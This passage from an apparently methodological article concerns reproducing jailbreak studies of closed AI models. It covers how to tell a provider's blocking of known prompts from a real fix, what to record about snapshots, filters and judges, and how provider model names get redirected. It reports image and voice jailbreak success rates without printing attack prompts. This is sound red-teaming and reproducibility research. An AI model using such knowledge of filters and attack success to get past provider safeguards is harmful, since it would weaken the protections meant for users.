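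The older study *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. It compared successive versions of a well-known family of prompts and found that the older versions worked less often, while the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI was banning prompt patterns as it became aware of them. That is plausible, but the older prompts may have been worse from the start.

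In Takemoto's results, newly generated inputs kept succeeding more than 80% of the time while the old hand-written prompts succeeded less often. But the new inputs came from a different type of attack, and the software searched for them on the snapshot under test. Their success shows that people could still get forbidden answers from GPT-3.5, but not whether OpenAI had repaired the weakness that the hand-written prompts exploited.

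The evidence for the November snapshot falls between the two readings and fits a defence that detected a style of prompt. The defence covered many prompts that OpenAI may never have seen individually, but it was sensitive to wording.

To tell apart the possible explanations for a changed success rate, a team needs to make new inputs for the same requests using the original method. It then sends the old and new inputs to the target in random order, with the same judge and number of tries. It also needs to test the new inputs on an open model on which the original attack worked, because a new input that fails everywhere may just be badly made. If the original attack involved a search on the target, the new one should get the same search budget.

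| Old files on the target | New inputs on the target | New inputs on the open model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeed | Succeed | The provider blocked the examples |
| Fail | Fail | Succeed | The provider repaired the weakness or added a broad filter |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Undetermined, because the rebuild may be faulty |
| Succeed | Fail | Fail | The rebuild is faulty |
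| Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | Neither a block nor a repair |

These readings assume that the old files worked on an earlier version of the target. If they never did, there is no drop in success to explain.

The second row combines two causes because outsiders often can't tell them apart. For people who use only that product, a broad filter may be as good as a repair. A filter is less reassuring for a company that buys the same model through a reseller with different filters. The result also applies only to the new inputs the team made. If all 100 fail, the true success rate could still be 3% or 4%, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

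Partial results are likely. If the attack originally succeeded 30% of the time, but the old files now succeed 2% of the time and the rebuilt inputs 15%, the provider may have blocked the old files and also reduced the underlying weakness. The rebuilt inputs might also just be weaker than the old files, and comparing the two on the open model gives a rough idea of how much weaker.

Ford and colleagues sent the same prompts in both phases and didn't build new ones, so the falling success rates for Pixtral and Qwen could come from either a repair or a block. The prompts do seem to have stayed useful, since the rates for GPT and Claude went up.

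### Claims that outlast the model

Once a provider retires the target model, nobody outside the company can normally check the exact success rate a paper reported. But papers usually make other claims too, and some of those can be checked without the model.

**The claim that a system failed on a certain date** needs only one forbidden answer as evidence, and a success rate of zero in 2026 doesn't contradict a success in 2024. The claim can still be wrong if the judge misread the answer or the paper names the wrong system, so checking it requires the saved answer and records of what was running. The 2024 voice study's result for the ChatGPT app still stands as a claim of this kind.

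Gong and colleagues argued that safety training on text didn't fully carry over to images. Researchers can test that idea on any model that reads images, including open ones whose weights they have saved. If the attack works on several unrelated models, that is evidence of a class of weakness, and the loss of GPT-4V hardly matters. But success on old or open models doesn't show that a current closed model has the same weakness, so researchers need to test that model separately.

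A claim that one model was safer than another can hold despite errors in the method if the same team tested both models at about the same time, with the same inputs, tries and judge, because many such errors affect both rates. In Ford and colleagues' study, the order from safest to least safe was Claude, GPT, Qwen and Pixtral in both generations. The order stays the same if only moderate or worse harm counts, even though the direction of GPT's change between generations reverses.

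The order of models in a ranking can depend on the type of input, as well as on a judge's uneven errors. In Van Doren and Ford's results, GPT-4o was far safer than Qwen VL Plus with images (8% against 45%), but with text alone the two were almost level (30% and 32%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results support the claim that GPT-4o was safer than Qwen VL Plus against these image prompts, which can remain true after both models are no longer available, but they don't show that it was safer in general.

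A claim about the present, such as "this assistant is vulnerable," becomes uncertain as soon as the provider changes the system. "The provider has fixed it" was an inference from the start. If the old model is gone, a team can still test the current one and report the result with its own date, but that result is a new finding and doesn't confirm or refute the earlier one.

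## Reporting a result so that it can be checked later

Most of the facts a later team needs are on the testers' computer while the experiment runs. The API usually returns the model's name with each answer, and the script can log each input and the time it was sent. If nobody saves these details, they often can't be recovered once the provider has changed or withdrawn the model.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that papers specify the exact model snapshot, for example by endpoint version, commit ID (a code identifying one saved version of a set of files) or access date. A commit ID works well for an open model because anyone can keep the files. Closed models have no public commit ID, and an access date helps only if someone can find out what the provider was running that day. A closed-model study therefore needs a longer record, though a script can collect most of it.

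### A record for an image test

This is a minimum record for a test of 160 attack images on Vela, the invented assistant, with ten tries per image.

| Field | Entry | What it can later rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Requested `vela-3`; every response returned `vela-3-2026-06-10` | A different snapshot |
| Provider | Vela's own API, version 2026-09-01, standard account | A reseller's filters, or an account with looser rules |
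| Dates and times | 3 to 5 November 2026, with a time for every call | An announced update partway through |
| Settings | Default temperature (the API accepts no other), medium reasoning, 1,000-token limit, fallback off, oversized images rejected | Different randomness, cut-off answers, a substitute model, shrunken images |
| System prompt | None | Extra instructions that made the model stricter |
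| Input files | 160 PNG images and their accompanying text, with a hash for each file | Rebuilt or re-saved images |
| Raw answers | 1,600 complete responses with stop reasons: 320 blocked, 1,040 refused, 80 misread, 160 answered | A new filter or an image fault mistaken for a safer model |
| Counting rule | At least one success in ten tries: 48 of 160 requests (30%). Single tries: 144 of 1,600 (9%) | A different number of tries |
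| Judge | An open model, with its instructions and a hash of its weights | A stricter or more lenient judge |
| Controls, same days | Plain requests, ten tries each: 8 of 160 succeeded. Harmless twins, one try each: 4 blocked, 6 misread, 150 answered | A model that would have answered anyway, a restricted account, a broken image system |

Suppose a second team sends the same files in November 2027 and gets 8 successes out of 160. The team first checks the identifier in its own responses. If it is now `vela-4-2027-05-02`, the two studies attacked different models. If the identifier and the hashes match, the team runs the original judge on the original answers, and another count of 48 means the judge hasn't changed. The team then compares the outcomes. A rise in blocked tries from 320 to about 1,200 would suggest that a filter caused the difference, while a similar rise in refusals would suggest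 that the model did, unless a filter acted without leaving a signal.

The API version is easy to forget because it usually sits in a line of code that nobody edits. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists `temperature` and two related settings as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Requests that include them return an error in that version. Earlier versions reject non-default values only on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude 4.7 and later models. If two teams attacked Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, one with the October version and one with an earlier version, only the second could set the temperature to zero. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026.

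The record should also be stored outside the provider's platform. OpenAI used to let developers store prompts on its servers and refer to them by ID, and it ran a separate service for storing and scoring tests. It scheduled both to shut down on 30 November 2026. If a paper gave only the ID of its system prompt, the prompt is probably lost unless the authors kept a copy.

Where the API returns log probabilities, the testers can include ten replies to the prompt "x" from the first day of testing and ten from the last. A longer prompt would hardly help, since Chauvin and colleagues found that a 33-token prompt, the longest they tried, detected changes only about 1% better than the shortest. The replies contain nothing dangerous, so the testers can publish them and give later teams a baseline for the model's text behaviour.

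Raw answers are harder to publish because the successful ones contain forbidden material. A reasonable compromise is to release the stop reason and score for every try, and keep the answers in an institution's archive for researchers who ask. An institution's archive is better than a personal laptop because somebody may need the record in three years.

### A record for a voice test in an app

Voice apps show less about the system, so testers have to write down more themselves. The next record describes a test in which a team played 30 recordings to Vela's phone app, three times each. The judge is the same as in the image test, and the provider's system prompt is hidden.

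| Field | Entry | What it can later rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | None shown during the conversation. Release notes that day: Vela Voice 2. Text model chosen in the menu: Vela 3, medium reasoning | A change of voice or text model, if the provider announced it |
| App and account | iPhone app 7.4.1, paid plan, the Netherlands, new account, memory off | A model for other plans or countries, or material from earlier chats |
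| Dates and times | 4 November 2026, 13:05 to 18:40 UTC, with a start time for each conversation | A switch to a smaller model after heavy use, if success doesn't change during the day |
| Sound path | Laptop to phone by cable, with the volume setting | Room noise or a different loudspeaker |
| Input files | 30 WAV files with hashes, plus the name and version of the speech generator | Remade recordings that only sound the same |
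| Raw answers | Recordings of both sides of 90 conversations: 14 ended with a safety message, 49 refusals, 6 misheard, 21 answered | Lost speech or an audible intervention mistaken for a refusal |
| Counting rule | At least one success in three tries: 12 of 30 requests (40%). Single tries: 20 of 90 (22%) | A different number of tries |
| Controls, same day | 30 harmless recordings in the same voice: 29 answered, 1 misheard | A bad connection or a restricted account |

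Some of these entries are weaker evidence than their counterparts in the image test. The release notes show which model the provider had announced, but a different one may have answered, for example if a gradual release had not reached the testers' account. It helps to include a screenshot of the settings and to note anything the testers looked for and couldn't find, such as "No model name shown", because a later reader can't tell from an empty field whether they looked.

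A report should record the reasoning level because it can determine which text model is used. In OpenAI's published launch tests for GPT-Live, the Instant setting used GPT-5.5 Instant in the background, while Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking. If a paper omits the level, readers can't be sure which text model was used, even if they know the exact date.

Saved recordings may also help settle later doubts about whether an assistant really spoke a forbidden answer. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a watermark called SynthID, and a public tool from OpenAI can detect signs that an audio file came from its systems. Judging by OpenAI's announcement, the watermark doesn't identify the model version. A direct digital recording is safer than a copy made through a loudspeaker and microphone, which might not preserve the watermark.

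### Which model names stay fixed

An identifier is useful only if the reader knows what the provider promises about it. The three largest providers of closed models have different rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Snapshots, with or without a date | Every full model ID | None guaranteed; stable models "usually don't change" |
| Names that can move | Aliases, such as `gpt-5.6` | Short names of models before Claude 4.6, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` | `latest` aliases, and names of models that Google has replaced |
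| Promised notice | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days before retirement | 2 weeks before a `latest` alias moves |
| After withdrawal | Requests fail | Requests fail | Requests may go to a newer model |

OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". A customer could read this as covering filters, since they affect behaviour, but the page doesn't mention them. It lists only one name, `gpt-6-astra`, apparently for both the alias and the snapshot. The date of a test is therefore worth recording even though the name is supposed to refer to a fixed version, because the name wouldn't distinguish a second version from the first.

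OpenAI may shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons, in which case it promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible". It also gave three months' notice instead of six for GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, although none of them has "preview" in its name or looks like a specialised variant. The deprecation page doesn't explain the shorter notice.

OpenAI can retire a model from the ChatGPT app and the API on different dates. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, and that the API would not change for the time being. A study of GPT-4o in the app became impossible to repeat at least eleven months before a study of the API's last GPT-4o snapshots will.

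Anthropic makes the most explicit promise, stating that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and that an improved version gets a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the filters and other systems around the model. If a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, Anthropic considers an update to these systems the most likely cause.

The guarantee doesn't cover every short name either. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its programming tool, the alias `opus` means Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's Agent Platform but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. A tester who copies "Opus" from the tool's menu into a paper could mean either model.

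Retirement dates can also differ by platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models in Ford and colleagues' image study, left Anthropic's own API on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules. A team whose snapshot has been retired can check whether another company still serves it, though its filters may differ.

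### Google's redirected names

In 2025, one of Google's dated model names pointed to three different models in less than three months. On 4 April, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On 6 May, it released a newer preview and announced that the March name would automatically point to it. On 26 June, it redirected the names of both previews to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

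Google announced each of these updates in its changelog, but a script that requested the March version kept running without an error. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a customer who had requested the March version spent hours looking for a mistake in the code before noticing the May identifier in the response's `modelVersion` field. The returned identifier was correct, so a record of only the requested name would have misidentified the model.

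Google also offered a free experimental version under a second March name, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), another user reported on 7 May that this endpoint still returned its own March identifier. Google shut it down on 26 June. If a paper reports that tests in late May 2025 used "the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro", the model tested depends on which of the two names the researchers used.

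Google has continued the practice and extended it to stable models. In October 2026, it redirected `gemini-3.7-flash`, which had been generally available for only eight weeks, and the changelog has no earlier entry about its replacement. On the same day, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`.

A provider's statement that a model will stay available can also become outdated quickly. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said it hadn't deprecated them and would keep serving them "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash` since 1 December, and requests for `gemini-2.5-flash` to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`. Requests for `gemini-4-argon`, which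 became generally available on 13 October, will go to `gemini-4-carbon` from 15 December.

Jia and colleagues' image benchmark of December 2025 includes Gemini 2.5 Flash under its undated name. Anyone who runs the same script this week may get answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is two generations later by number and belongs to a smaller class of model. Some old requests will fail because the new model doesn't accept all the old settings. For a reproduction, that is better than getting answers from a different model without noticing.

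On Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, a retired model name typically returns an error instead of leading to a newer model. Shutdown dates may also differ between Google's services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asks why one Google page gives no shutdown date for that model while another gives 20 October 2026. Testers should therefore record which Google service they used, because "Provider: Google" is incomplete.

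### An open model as a permanent reference

Testers can also run the same inputs on an open model, on the same days and with the same judge, so that their record includes a model nobody can later change or withdraw. They save a copy of the weights and write down its hash, its compression level and the software that ran it.

Suppose the 160 images succeed on 60% of requests on the open model and 30% on Vela. If a later team gets 59% and 5%, the images, the code and the judge probably still work, so the drop comes from Vela, its filters or the way it handled the inputs. If the team gets 30% and 15%, both rates have halved, and the team should look for a damaged file or a changed judge before drawing any conclusion about Vela.

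An attack that never succeeds on the open reference model can't reveal a fault in the rebuilt images, because its success rate is already zero. For images optimised on an open stand-in, the stand-in is usually the best reference, since such images may have almost no effect on other models. If the closed model takes in sound directly, a voice test needs an open reference model that does too. A reference that receives only transcripts wouldn't reveal a fault in the recordings that changed the sound but not the words.

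The open model can't take the place of the closed one. It has had different safety training, receives images in a different form, and normally runs without the provider's filters. Evertz and colleagues call it a "surrogate fallacy" to draw conclusions about one model from another that doesn't represent it, and they found this in more than a fifth of the papers they reviewed. In their view, extending a claim from one model family to another generally requires experimental support. A stable 60% on the open model therefore doesn't show whether Vela is still at 30%.

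The change in the open model's rate also can't be used to convert Vela's. If a stricter judge lowers the open model's rate from 60% to 30%, doubling Vela's new rate won't recover the old one. The judge may treat the two models' styles of answer differently, and it may not have missed any of Vela's successes. The team has to rescore Vela's saved answers, which is another reason to keep them.

### What providers could add, and their objections

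Even a careful record can't show what the provider did to its filters. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to verify that a supposedly fixed endpoint stays the same. After the 2025 redirect, a forum user called H_Express urged Google to state whether dated endpoints were permanent and when it might redirect or remove them. Clear rules on these points would help researchers who repeat jailbreaks, as would a public log of changes to safety layers, a version code in every answer and access to withdrawn snapshots.

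The log would extend what providers already publish. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records updates to ChatGPT in some detail. An entry for August 2026 mentions copy edits to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic announced its August update to the Fable models' biology classifier, so providers can announce filter changes too. A useful log entry would give the date, the affected models and whether the change concerned text, images or sound.

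A provider can log a change after making it, so keeping a log needn't delay urgent fixes. When a working attack spreads, users are safer if the provider blocks it within hours, and a notice period would leave the weakness open. A log entry the following week would be as useful as advance notice to a team checking the result later.

The harder objection is that notices help attackers. A detailed entry could reveal which feature of an image the new filter detects, or that the provider has strengthened its checks on images but not yet on speech. This is a good reason not to describe how a filter works, but a much weaker reason not to publish the date of a change, because attackers can already learn that something has changed by sending their old attack again. Researchers can do the same, but they can't tell from a fall in the success rate whether a filter or the model caused it. A dated entry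 might show which. If even the type of input is sensitive, the provider could withhold that detail for a few months.

A version code in each answer would make many of the statistical tests for silent updates unnecessary. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` was a step in this direction, but separate codes for the model, the filters and everything else would be more useful. Routine maintenance could change a single code every few days, and nobody would know which changes mattered.

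Providers have good reason to be careful about extra information in responses. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used log probabilities to recover parts of users' prompts and to work out undisclosed details of a model, such as the size of its internal layers. A random code would reveal only that something had changed.

The code might also help providers. Chauvin and colleagues report that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the assistant Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A public code that covered the system prompt could have shown outsiders when each change began, provided the employees couldn't also control the code.

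Access to withdrawn snapshots is the most expensive request. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, and Google gave a similar reason when it restricted Gemini 2.5. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists user support, evaluation and safety monitoring among the costs of an extra model. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. An old model may also be unsafe to offer, since it lacks later safety training and attackers may have had years to collect working jailbreaks.

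These are strong reasons not to keep every old model open to the public, but research access could be much narrower. The image test described above took 3,360 calls to Vela, including controls, a tiny number compared with a commercial service's traffic. A provider could load an old snapshot for one week a year and admit only vetted teams. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already offers two levels of access to approved security specialists. Withdrawal isn't always final either. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in 2025 after paying users complained, although it had removed the model only shortly before and had never stopped serving it through the API.

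Anthropic has taken some steps towards meeting this request. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies" when it retires them. It has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". It gives no date, so a team can't plan an experiment around regaining access.

Even if Anthropic reopens an old Claude model, the weights will restore only part of the system that researchers attacked. Anthropic's page on model retirements doesn't mention keeping the safety classifiers, the router or the software that prepared the images. With the weights alone, a team could test whether the model would have answered a forbidden request, but it would also need the filters from that date to test whether the product would have let the answer through.
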